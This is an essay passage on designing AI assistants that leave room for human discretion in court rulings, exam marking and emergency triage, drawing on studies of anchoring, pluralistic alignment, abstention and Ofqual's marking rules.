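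If the figures are 99% and 1%, the weighted lottery loses the same one point on average. But if the second patient won, it would be very unfair to the first, an objection that Jain and colleagues take from the philosopher Brad Hooker. They therefore also propose a partial lottery, which gives half the places to the strongest candidates and draws lots for the rest among people near the cutoff. In one simulation, this lowered expected quality by about 2% and reduced the number of people everyone rejected by more than 20%, as long as there were more than two decision-makers.

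Hedden and Raghavan aren't convinced that fairness requires any of this. It may only require giving the good to whoever has the strongest claim. Even if Broome is right, adding chance can make things worse. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first person the good for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

Creel and Hellman prefer to choose at random among models that are equally accurate overall. Suppose that ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model finds all of them except Juan, and another finds all of them except Alice. If each employer picks one of the two models at random, neither Juan nor Alice is rejected by every employer, and each employer can still explain its model's choices.

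Lotteries suit hospitals and charities better than courts. Jain and colleagues say that randomizing criminal justice would be unfair because a court has to judge each defendant separately, not in competition with others. Their point also applies to late filings. If two builders have equally good excuses, a court can excuse both, whereas a hospital can't give one kidney to two patients.

An assistant that randomised its recommendations could still reproduce a split among judges, for example by recommending that the judge excuse the delay in 70% of cases like the builder's and refuse in the other 30%. But on Hart's account, a person who decides on a whim isn't exercising discretion, and a random draw has no more reason behind it than a whim. Jain and colleagues don't regard human inconsistency as a good substitute for a lottery, because social bias often concentrates the bad results on people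 from marginalised groups. But a judge who disagrees with a colleague usually has a reason, which the losing party can challenge and other judges can learn from.

How much a court's rulings vary is therefore weak evidence of whether its judges are using their discretion. In the invented results of the late-filing experiment, judges who each read one of two opposing drafts, chosen at random, disagreed almost as much as judges without AI, even though the drafts had determined many of their rulings.

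## Ways an assistant can leave room for judgment

A judge can sign a good draft without noticing that the law allowed another ruling. An assistant can lower that risk in several ways, which differ mainly in how much help it withholds. It can recommend a ruling and point out where it made a choice, or decline to recommend anything. Researchers have tested most of the designs between these two, but nearly always on questions with right answers. The results are therefore better evidence of how people handle good and bad advice than of how judges use discretion.

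### Marking the choices in a recommendation

An assistant that recommends excusing the builder's late filing could add a short note to its draft:

> This draft gives the surgery more weight than the earlier warning. The rule does not set either weight, so a court that gave the warning more weight could refuse.

In the bail example, the note would state the ratio of harms used in the recommendation. The judge would still get a finished draft and would spend a few seconds reading the note.

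In *Invisible Judgments*, an article for Thomson Reuters, Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, argues that a ruling rests on dozens of "micro-judgments", such as which brief to read first and which facts to stress. She says current AI tools make these in seconds and hide them behind a polished answer. She wants software that pauses for the judge at the few most likely to change the result. It might ask the judge to frame the issue, then show that wording beside the parties' own in case the judge has copied one side's brief. It might also flag an assumption, such as that a lawyer's colleague knew about a deadline. Braswell already gets some of this by giving an AI tool standing instructions, but the tool follows them inconsistently.

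Nobody has tested her proposal, and she acknowledges its risks. A checkpoint could reinforce a judge's first instinct instead of testing it. Storing those instincts also creates a record of private deliberation, which she would protect like a draft opinion. Because choosing what to flag is itself a judgment, she wants the software to ask questions rather than state conclusions.

The note might also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Software can check this without taking up the judge's time by removing the surgery from the file and rerunning the analysis, then doing the same with the warning. If the draft still excuses the delay when the file mentions no surgery, the note is misleading.

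Schwartz's "agentic referee" would let the parties choose which points need a judge. With both sides' consent, an AI would propose rulings on, for example, a long dispute about which documents each side must hand over. Both sides would read the proposal, and a judge would decide afresh any point that either side challenged. This could save a lot of time, since the first free date for a motion was over four months away in the department where Schwartz sat until recently. Opponents also have good reason to look for choices hidden in the proposal. Schwartz would limit the process to parties with lawyers and roughly equal resources, and leave the most severe penalties to a human judge. The drawback is that a judge never considers a point nobody challenges, and some points will go unchallenged only because objecting isn't worth the expense.

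### Showing the range of answers

An assistant can also present several rulings side by side. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways for a model to reflect disagreement in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024):

- **Overton pluralism.** The model gives every reasonable answer. If *W*(*x*) is the set of reasonable answers to a question *x*, the model's output is *M*(*x*) = *W*(*x*). For the late filing, that means all the permitted rulings, including the conditional one. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.)
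- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully adopts a viewpoint on request, such as that of a judge who puts deadlines first.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model's answers match the proportions in some population. If 60% of judges would excuse the delay, the model excuses it in 60% of its runs.

Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer about as often as a given population would, suits simulated surveys better than advice. A judge who asks once gets a single answer drawn at random. If 60% of the population favored one answer, she would learn more from being told that figure, provided somebody had measured it.

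Steerable pluralism would let a court or a judge set the weights openly. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies the idea to organisations with their own policies, and requires the model to follow a policy's reasoning instead of imitating its results. In one field the researchers tested, models that were about equally accurate on outcomes differed greatly in how well they followed the reasoning, so a court that checked only outcomes could miss this. Choosing the settings may also make people less careful. In an experiment described in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), people who believed they had customised a recommendation system were more likely to follow its advice, whether or not it was accurate.

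Overton pluralism fits Hart's view of discretion best, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable enough to list. Listing every ruling that appeals courts have upheld would make the list too long, since the court in the Barrett case would have upheld either ruling about the man with the twitch. The assistant should also give the best argument for each answer. A full page for the favoured ruling and one line for each alternative would influence the judge almost as much as a plain recommendation.

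Models rarely offer a range of perspectives unprompted, and those in the ValuePrism study nearly always picked one option. Developers can train models to offer a range, though. Earlier systems combined several models, each representing a community, with another model that summarised their responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives.

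A court could also change the interface instead of the model. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that an ordinary chat window is a poor tool for judges because it shows only one answer, which hides how much the answers vary. In March 2025 they repeated Judge Newsom's question about the trampoline using ChainForge, a free program that sends a question to several models many times and shows the replies together. Eight of GPT-4's ten replies called the work landscaping, and the other two leaned that way. All ten replies from Gemini 1.5, the successor to the Bard model that had told Newsom there was no right answer, leaned against it.

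The combined table shows that the answer depended on the choice of model, though someone who had asked only one of the models ten times would have thought the question settled. The table doesn't show how ordinary speakers would divide, and Nielsen and colleagues warn against treating agreement among models as proof of correctness. They also doubt that asking a chatbot for the best arguments on both sides is enough, because a judge who reads them in a chat window may still anchor on what she sees.

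### Several advisers and one dissent

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested what happens when people see more than one AI opinion. In an online experiment, 260 people each made 50 predictions about whether someone earned over $50,000, would reoffend, or would want a second date. Participants recorded an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Each adviser was a simple model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

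Three advisers beat one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers showed no statistically significant improvement over one on any task.

Dissent had a larger effect. When all three advisers gave the same wrong answer about income, only 21% of people who had started with the right answer kept it. When one adviser dissented from a wrong majority, 60% kept it. The figures for reoffending were 42% and 75%. But dissent also weakened good advice. People who began with a wrong answer about income switched to the right one 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it and 46% of the time when only two did. The advisers may have disagreed mostly about the harder profiles, so dissent might not explain the whole difference. When five advisers split three to two, their advice didn't improve accuracy.

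When a case is contested, the majority has no correct answer to offer, so protecting people's freedom to disagree matters more than it otherwise would, and the risk of weakening good advice matters less. A single well-argued dissent may be enough to give people that freedom.

For *Interacting with AI at Work*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen (2025) held discussions with 12 British judges, including five from the UK Supreme Court, which usually hears cases in panels of five. One participant valued these panels because they allow more than one opinion. Another presumed that an AI would make them pointless because it would have a single line of reasoning.

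An assistant can play devil's advocate by arguing against whatever a group is about to decide. According to the research review in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), people often do this badly because they struggle to argue for something they don't believe. The review also describes an experiment in which a language model challenged groups making risk predictions. Under some conditions, the groups examined the information more carefully and made better decisions.

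The instructions for such a tool can leave people to decide how much each consideration matters. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups chose among job applicants. The researchers told the model to name the group's favourite, pick a rival and argue for the rival in no more than 75 words. It could cite only facts about the applicants and could not claim that one quality mattered more than another. A devil's advocate for late filings could work the same way, by reminding a judge who is about to excuse the builder that a colleague could have asked for more time.

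A challenge from an assistant can also support a person who already disagrees. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member of a group felt less isolated when an AI devil's advocate joined in. Another thought the challenge was a waste of energy if the outcome stayed the same.

### Asking for the judge's own view first

Judge Brandt could write down a provisional ruling before she opens the draft. Researchers call designs like this cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen. Hospitals and airlines used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose long before language models.

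*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and Malaya, 2021) tested ways of presenting an AI's advice to 199 people doing a nutrition task. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions with three designs meant to make people think more carefully, one of which made them answer before seeing the advice, than when the suggestions were only explained. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Later work has complicated that result. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the same designs also made people less willing to follow correct advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the designs that worked best tended to frustrate people most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased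 AI advice on psychiatric assessments of violence risk. *Who Does What?* (2026) reports that some researchers have found forcing can worsen automation bias.

An experiment on mock criminal cases suggests why the results vary. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain read witness statements and rate a defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. Half gave their rating before seeing an assessment from a supposed AI, and the other half saw the assessment first. In the third case, the assessment contradicted the witnesses.

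Of the people who had not yet seen the wrong assessment, 66.2% rated that case correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. This gap measures the effect of seeing bad advice, so it isn't strong support for asking people first. Once both groups had seen the assessment and could confirm or change their ratings, 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Writing down a correct answer first often didn't keep people from changing it. In the two cases where the AI's advice was correct, people did worse without it. Of those who saw its assessment first, 63.2% rated both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who hadn't seen it yet.

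In a randomised trial, it made little overall difference whether doctors saw an AI's opinion before or after giving their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups wasn't statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 percentage points better. So on questions with good answers, having people give their own view before they see the AI's can lead to worse answers.

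In the trial group that answered first, the physicians pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Although the model was instructed to analyse the case independently, its answers seemed to follow theirs. One of the British judges had said that AI avoids confirmation bias because "The AI doesn't know what you think the answer is," but that advantage is lost if a judge types in her view first.

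In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published medical cases. Each model analysed a case alone, then again after reading a clinician's list of possible diagnoses. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 configurations and reached 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. With an expert's list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often, though partly because they copied it from the list. Telling three of the models that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy they had lost after reading a misleading list.

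The simplest remedy is to hide the judge's view from the model. Software can store Brandt's provisional ruling separately, let the model finish its analysis, and only then show her both. She gets an independent second opinion and a written record of what she thought before reading it.

### Giving evidence without a ranking

An assistant can also help a judge test a ruling without proposing one. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls this "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The assistant may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the person picks an option to examine, and the assistant gives the evidence for and against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version for skin cancer that shows how features of a photograph count for or against each possible diagnosis.

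These tools often use a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a piece of evidence *e*, it is

weight(*h* : *e*) = log( Pr(*e* | *h*) / Pr(*e* | not *h*) )

If an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other marks, the ratio is 3 and the weight is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

In two experiments, *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach with an ordinary recommendation and with explanations alone. People given the evidence decided more accurately than people given a recommendation and followed fewer wrong suggestions, though they also ignored good evidence slightly more often. They relied on the evidence more than on their own background knowledge. That is good in diagnosis but less clearly so for a judge, whose experience is part of why the law gives her discretion.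 A second test, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), showed people evidence only when they asked for it. They made little use of it, and their decisions did not improve significantly.

The formula could help a judge decide a question of fact, such as whether the lawyer's colleague knew about the deadline, because the answer is either true or false and some evidence is more likely if it is true. It can't measure how strongly emergency surgery supports a finding of good cause, because on Hart's view the surgery isn't evidence of any hidden fact. A tool that gave the surgery +2 and the earlier warning −1 would have made the judge's choice, leaving only the addition. For contested cases, the assistant should list the reasons in words. Since they have to appear in some order, the software could vary it or let the judge pick which side to read first.

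### Declining to decide

An assistant withholds the most when it abstains. It can still summarise the file, check citations and name what is missing, but it recommends no outcome. It might abstain because the file lacks a fact that the decision requires, or for the quite different reason that the facts are complete and the law leaves the choice to the judge. The best research is on missing facts.

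Michigan officials introduced an automated system for unemployment claims that had no way to recognise insufficient evidence, and it wrongly accused over 20,000 people of fraud. In *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labour department on the same kind of claims. They wrote 250 questions based on Colorado law and the department's training materials, and left one to four critical facts out of 56% of them. The right response to those incomplete questions was to ask for more information.

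With a standard prompt, four leading systems gave that response in an average of only 15% of the incomplete cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially likely to reject claims, finding the claimant ineligible in 68% of these cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. The researchers then gave three of the systems detailed instructions, including one to withhold a decision if a critical fact was missing.

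| System | Complete cases right, standard prompt | Incomplete cases right, standard prompt | Complete cases right, detailed instructions | Incomplete cases right, detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | – | – |

The instructions made GPT 5.2 much better at spotting gaps, but it also began to withhold decisions in cases it could have decided. To avoid this trade-off, the researchers built a method called SPEC, which splits the work into stages:

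1. The software retrieves the relevant statutes, case law and official guidance in full.
2. One model turns them into a checklist of requirements, without assessing the claim.
3. A second model compares each requirement with the facts and marks it as satisfied, quoting the passage that satisfies it, or as unaddressed. It treats undisputed statements as true but assumes nothing from silence, and it counts a conflict between the worker and the employer as a gap.
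4. A third model reviews this work, can overturn it, and decides whether any remaining gap could change the outcome.
5. If no critical gap remains, the software decides the claim. Otherwise, it reports what is missing.

The software decides a case only when the facts satisfy every critical requirement. Running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method was right in 89% of complete cases and 89% of incomplete ones. When the researchers merged the independent review with the fact-checking stage, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%.

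Afane and colleagues expect SPEC's advantage to be larger in practice, because human officials in another study sought more facts in 87% of claims. That is true of the comparison with standard prompts, but not of the comparison with detailed instructions. If 87% of claims are incomplete, GPT 5.2 with detailed instructions would be right about 87% of the time (0.87 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.68), and SPEC's lead over it would shrink from nine points in the researchers' test to two. Real files are also messier than questions with a fact deleted, since people disagree about what happened and which facts matter.

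Newer models may be more cautious, but caution is hard to grade. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted half of the last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, noticed. In a sample of 50 replies, AI graders judged 66–84% appropriately cautious, while two independent clinicians judged 70% and 52% to be so. Some of the shortened messages were still answerable, which may explain part of the disagreement. A court that used one AI model to check whether another abstains properly would probably get too favourable a result.

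None of this involves abstaining because a question is left to human discretion. One of the Colorado questions involves a worker who quit after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Under the law, officials must decide whether the cut was "unreasonable", and the official guide lists factors such as the employer's finances and whether other workers accepted the same cut. SPEC would detect that the finances were missing from the file. Once the file covered every factor, it would decide whether the cut was unreasonable, even though competent officials might still disagree. To protect discretion, SPEC would need another possible result, stating that the facts are complete and the official should make the choice.

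Abstaining isn't always neutral, either. If the assistant gives no recommendation on the late filing and an overworked judge does nothing, the brief stays out and the builder probably loses.

### The developers' published rules

Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions through their own reasoning. It should give balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and by default it shouldn't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. One of Anthropic's reasons, which applies directly to courts, is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Claude should also avoid false balance and answer plainly where the evidence is clear.

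Under the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should have no agenda of their own, adopt an objective point of view by default, and describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly.

Both documents mainly cover politics, ethics and disputed evidence. A late filing is not a contentious public issue, and a judge who requests a draft order has asked for a recommendation, so a model that writes one doesn't break either company's rules. Both companies also let businesses that build on their models change many of these defaults. So in practice, a court's vendor decides whether the judge sees one draft ruling or three, unless the court specifies this in the contract.

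### False balance

An assistant misinforms a judge if it presents three rulings when the law supports only one, and the judge may even adopt a wrong one. For example, Hart's rule banning vehicles from a park clearly applies to a delivery van. The assistant could present a range of rulings only in contested cases, but it would have to recognise which cases are contested.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 motions are contested, and the assistant flags 80 of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 900. It then flags 170 motions, 90 of which have only one right answer. Asking the model repeatedly won't help much, as the ValuePrism study showed. Better signs that a motion is contested would be a rule containing "may" or "good cause", or a record of judges who split on similar facts.

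Flagging a clear case as contested does limited harm if the assistant shows how lopsided the case is. It can say "Nearly every judge would refuse, and here is the best argument against," whereas presenting the two sides in columns of equal length would be misleading. Failing to flag a contested case is harder to put right, because the judge never learns that there was anything to decide.

### Lost time and too many options

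Courts buy these tools because they are short of time. One of the British judges told Solovey and colleagues that a short summary with a suggested answer would save 10% of the judge's working time, or 48 minutes in an eight-hour day. Asking for the judge's view first uses some of that time. In the trial with physicians, asking first added 57 seconds per case, though a difference that size could have been chance. For a judge with forty motions a day, that would add up to 38 of the 48 minutes saved.

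If the software asks first only in flagged cases, the figure falls to six or seven minutes. Busy people may also need the protection more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved about halfway from their own estimates towards an AI's, and they seemed to move further under time pressure.

A judge can also learn less from too many options than from a few. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants benefited from three advisers but not from five that split three to two. An assistant could therefore show two or three rulings that differ substantially and mention the minor variants in a line.

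### Hiding a useful view

The most direct objection to abstention is that the assistant may know something useful. In the trial with physicians, the AI alone scored at least 87%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. A judge who follows Dworkin would want the model's opinion in contested cases too. Withholding it also seems to assume that she can't read an opinion without deferring to it.

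The assistant can meet most of this objection by waiting to give its view. It can set out the rulings, let the judge record a provisional choice, and then, if she asks, give its own view with the best argument against it. She loses no information, and she thinks about the question before reading the assistant's answer. Stating a view also has an advantage over hiding it, because a model that leans towards excusing the delay may put the surgery first and describe the warning briefly, even in a summary that recommends nothing. If the model states its lean, Brandt can allow for it, as she would with a colleague she knows to be lenient about deadlines.

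## Grading and triage as test cases

The case for consistency is stronger in grading and triage than in court. A judge can excuse one builder's late brief without taking anything from another builder, but exam candidates compete on one scale for university places and jobs, and patients in a crowded emergency department compete for the next free doctor. If one examiner or nurse is stricter than another, somebody loses out to a person with no better claim.

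### How far examiners agree

England's exam regulator, Ofqual, has unusually good data on examiners because of how exam boards check them. Senior examiners set a "definitive" mark for some of the real answers, and the boards mix these into each examiner's pile, about one in every 20, without telling the examiner which they are. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira used about 16 million of these checks from summer 2017 to estimate how often candidates get the grade that the definitive marks would give them.

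For a whole qualification, the chance of getting the "correct" grade ranged from 96% in one for mathematics to 52% in one for English language and literature. In every qualification, at least 95% of candidates got either that grade or one next to it. Tes' *Markers disagree with 'correct' grades on half of English literature exam papers* reports that an earlier Ofqual study of single papers put the chance at about 95% for French, 85% for physics and just over 50% for English literature.

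The 52% figure for essay marking depends on the width of the grades as well as on the examiners. Suppose a candidate's total mark varies by a standard deviation of three marks, depending on who marks the paper, and each grade covers ten marks. A candidate in the middle of a grade gets that grade 90% of the time, and one right on a boundary gets it about half the time. If candidates are spread evenly across the grade, the average is 76%. If the paper bunches candidates so closely that each grade covers only six marks, the same examiners give the right grade 61% of the time. Exam boards can therefore make grades more reliable by writing papers that spread candidates out, even if the marking doesn't improve.

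Rhead and colleagues also point out that the boards record only one definitive mark, even though a trained examiner could legitimately have given another. Critics tend to count every such difference as a mistake. HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* calculates that of every 100 students taking A levels (the main exams at 18) in English language, English literature and history, only about 20 get the right grade in all three. "Wrong" is too strong if an essay has no single correct mark. But giving equally good essays different marks can still be unfair to the candidates, even if both marks are reasonable, just as giving different sentences for the same crime can be unfair to defendants, even if both sentences are permitted.

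### Why a review can't replace a reasonable mark

A school that thinks a mark is too low can ask for a review. Under Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance (extracts)* (2016), the reviewer may change the mark only to correct a marking error, meaning a mark that "could not reasonably have been awarded". The reviewer goes through each question in order:

1. Look for administrative errors, such as an unmarked page, and correct them.
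2. If the question has only right and wrong marks, check that the examiner gave the right one.
3. If the question calls for academic judgment, correct any mistake that didn't involve judgment.
4. Then ask whether the examiner's judgment was unreasonable, for example because it was far too strict or had no apparent rationale.
5. Otherwise leave the mark alone, even if the reviewer would have given a different one.

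The reviewer must also record reasons. Like the appeals court in the Barrett case, a reviewer who upholds a mark isn't saying it was the only acceptable one.

Ofqual protects the first examiner's judgment mainly out of fairness to other candidates. It introduced the rule in 2016, after research found that reviewers were inconsistent and that students who asked for a review had an unfair advantage. Suppose a candidate is one mark below a grade boundary, and a second examiner's mark would be centred on the first with a standard deviation of three marks. A second opinion would then give the candidate a 43% chance of the higher grade, while a candidate one mark above the boundary wouldn't ask for one. If second opinions were available on request, grades would depend partly on which schools asked for them.

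FE News published a critic's example of how the rule affects an individual. A candidate gets 65 marks and a B, though other examiners would properly have given an A. The review finds no error and confirms the B. The critic calls the grade "ambiguous", the result of a lottery of examiners. That's a fair description, but offering second opinions on request would leave everyone else's grade dependent on which examiner they got. Averaging several examiners' marks would help every candidate, but it would be much more expensive.

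In summer 2025, reviewers found at least one marking error in 38.8% of the exam components they checked (198,880 of 513,045), according to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*. EdCentral reported that these reviews came from challenges to 301,980 grades, of which 72,875 changed. Schools tend to challenge marks that look suspicious, so the error rate across all papers is probably much lower.

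### The 2020 grading algorithm

When the pandemic led the government to cancel exams in 2020, teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual expected the grades to be generous, and more generous at some schools than at others, so it standardised them with a statistical formula. In each subject at each school, the share of students who would get a particular grade was roughly

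*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of students who got that grade at the school in recent years. The formula adjusts *C* by the difference between *q*, the share predicted from the current students' earlier exam results, and *p*, the share predicted the same way for past students. *r* is the proportion of current students with earlier results on record.

Suppose 10% of a school's history students usually got the top grade. Suppose also that the predictions were 12% for the current group and 9% for past groups, and that 80% of the current group had earlier results on record. The share of the current group getting the top grade would then be 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 9) = 12.4%, or three students in a class of 25. A student the teacher ranked fourth would miss the top grade, however good her work was.

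Ofqual's formula set about 39% of A-level grades below those teachers had submitted. The formula was also of little use for very small classes, so Ofqual relied wholly or partly on the teachers' more generous grades for those. Private schools have more small classes, and their share of top grades rose more than other schools' did. A strong student at a school with a weak record couldn't appeal on the ground that her work deserved a higher grade. After four days of protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the results and gave students their teachers' grades, unless the formula's were higher. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before.

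Ofqual kept the national results consistent with previous years and applied one formula to almost everyone. But two students who would have written equally good exams could get different grades because they went to different schools. The consistency that matters in grading is that equally good work gets the same grade, and the formula didn't assess any student's work. The teachers' grades that replaced the formula's were probably less consistent between schools, but each came from somebody who had read the student's work.

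### Language models as markers

A language model reads the work, so it avoids the main defect of the 2020 formula, but Ofqual still doesn't allow one to mark alone. In September 2023, it told exam boards that using AI as the sole marker broke its rules, partly because, as its policy paper explains, they require human judgment. Ofqual (2024) called this a precautionary approach. The rules define an assessor as "a person", according to Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. In January, Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) described AI as promising for checking human marking and training markers but "nowhere near ready" to take over important exams. Ofqual replaced the policy paper in July, but said in a notice quoted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* that its regulatory approach "remains the same".

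Williamson (2026), in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, found no general case for AI marking in important exams and asked for evidence on each qualification. Research on automated essay scoring mostly covers pieces of about 300 words, often written by people learning English, which the software scores for the quality of the writing. An A-level history essay is much longer, and the examiner has to judge an argument. Williamson also notes that some systems have performed differently for different demographic groups, and that a language model may not give the same answer the same mark twice.

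The industry is more confident. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of responses, and referred low-confidence responses to people. The association doesn't name the project or say what sort of questions it covered. That rate would be unremarkable for one-line factual answers but very good for longer ones, since studies in several countries have found that human markers agree exactly on six-mark questions only 46–75% of the time.

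Long answers are hard for people to grade as well. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), business experts ranked AI-written answers to management problems, which averaged about 7,500 words. The correlation between two experts' rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.34 to 0.43, so they put a random pair of answers in the same order about 67–72% of the time. Automatic scoring also fell short of the experts' judgment. The results suggest that "matches a human expert" is a vague standard for long written work, though these experts weren't trained examiners marking students.

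Ofqual's weakest reason seems to be its claim that models lack "true semantic understanding", because a candidate needs an accurate mark whether or not the marker understands the answer. The need to explain and challenge marks is a stronger reason. Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI were the primary marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026).

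The review rule might also miss a model's bias against certain essays. Exam boards could easily correct for a model that marked every essay too low. But if a model took two points off only the essays with unconventional arguments, each mark might still be within the reasonable range, so every review would uphold it. With human examiners, at least some of those essays would get a sympathetic reader.

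### What agreement with the average proves

Developers sometimes report that a model agrees with a panel's average more closely than the panel's members agree with one another. Part of this is arithmetic. If any two examiners' marks have a correlation of *r*, one examiner's marks and the average of *n* others have a correlation of

*r* / √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*)

With *r* = 0.6 and four others, that comes to 0.72. A fifth examiner agrees with the average better than with any individual because averaging removes some of the individuals' quirks. A model that scored 0.70 against the same average would exceed the 0.6 between individual examiners but still do slightly worse than the fifth examiner. A fair test compares the model with an examiner who was left out of the average.

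A model that passes this test has learned what the examiners have in common, which may include their shared mistakes. If they all give too much credit for length, a model that does the same will agree with them more than one that doesn't. The average can also hide disagreement. Suppose two examiners give an essay 12 and two give it 18. A model that gives 15 matches the average but neither of the marks they gave. For the candidate, 15 may well be fairer than a mark of 12 or 18 that depends on who the examiner is, but matching the average doesn't show that the essay is worth 15. Williamson likewise says that agreement with human marks doesn't by itself show that a marking system is valid.

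### One essay and three replies

In a hypothetical case, a history student's essay argues that Chartism, the campaign for working men's votes in Victorian Britain, was largely a religious movement. The argument is unusual and well supported, but the essay says little about the economic causes in the mark scheme. An assistant could give it 21 out of 30, with reasons. It could say that any mark from 18 to 23 is defensible and explain what would justify a higher or lower mark within that range. Or it could list where the essay meets the criteria and where it falls short, without suggesting a mark.

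When examiners are marking the whole year's papers, a single mark is the most useful, because every candidate needs one grade and similar essays should get similar marks. If examiners saw a range, strict ones could choose 18 and generous ones 23, and a candidate's mark would again depend on who marked the essay. A list without a mark might help to train new examiners but wouldn't bring experienced examiners' marks closer together. To satisfy Ofqual's rules, a person should mark the essay first. The board can then use the assistant's mark as a check and send the essay to a senior examiner if the two marks differ widely.

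For a review, the range is better than a single mark. Suppose the first examiner gave the essay 19. A reviewer who reads "21" may be tempted to add two marks, which the rule forbids. The reviewer has to decide whether 19 was reasonable, and the range of 18 to 23 suggests that it was. If the first examiner had given 12, the same range would point to a probable error.

If the mark scheme barely covers an argument like this one, the assistant should say so and not recommend a mark. Senior examiners could then decide how all markers should treat such essays, so candidates would still be marked to a common standard, set by people with the authority to set it.

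### Sorting patients by urgency

Emergency departments use triage to decide who needs treatment first, which is largely a factual question. A woman with an aching jaw either is or isn't having a heart attack, and the hospital will usually know within hours.

Many hospitals triage patients with the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Patients at level 1 need an immediate lifesaving intervention. Level 2 is for people at high risk, newly confused or in severe distress. The nurse sorts everyone else by how many types of resource, such as blood tests or scans, they will probably need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5. Dangerous vital signs can move a patient from level 3 to level 2.

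Nurses agree fairly well on these levels. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Mirhaghi and colleagues estimated their agreement at about 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Sax and colleagues in 2023 compared the levels assigned in 5.3 million visits to Northern California hospitals with the care patients later needed, they found that about a third of the levels were wrong. Most of those patients were less urgent than the nurse had thought, but around 3% of all patients were more urgent.

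Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of language models on this task in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, using 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki. Twenty-five emergency doctors had assigned the triage levels when the patients arrived. Seven models from 2025 then received each patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs, with a single prompt asking them to assign a level, choose a clinic and predict whether the patient would be admitted.

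The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of patients whom the doctor put at level *i* and the model at level *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance. Because the formula squares the gap, a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap.

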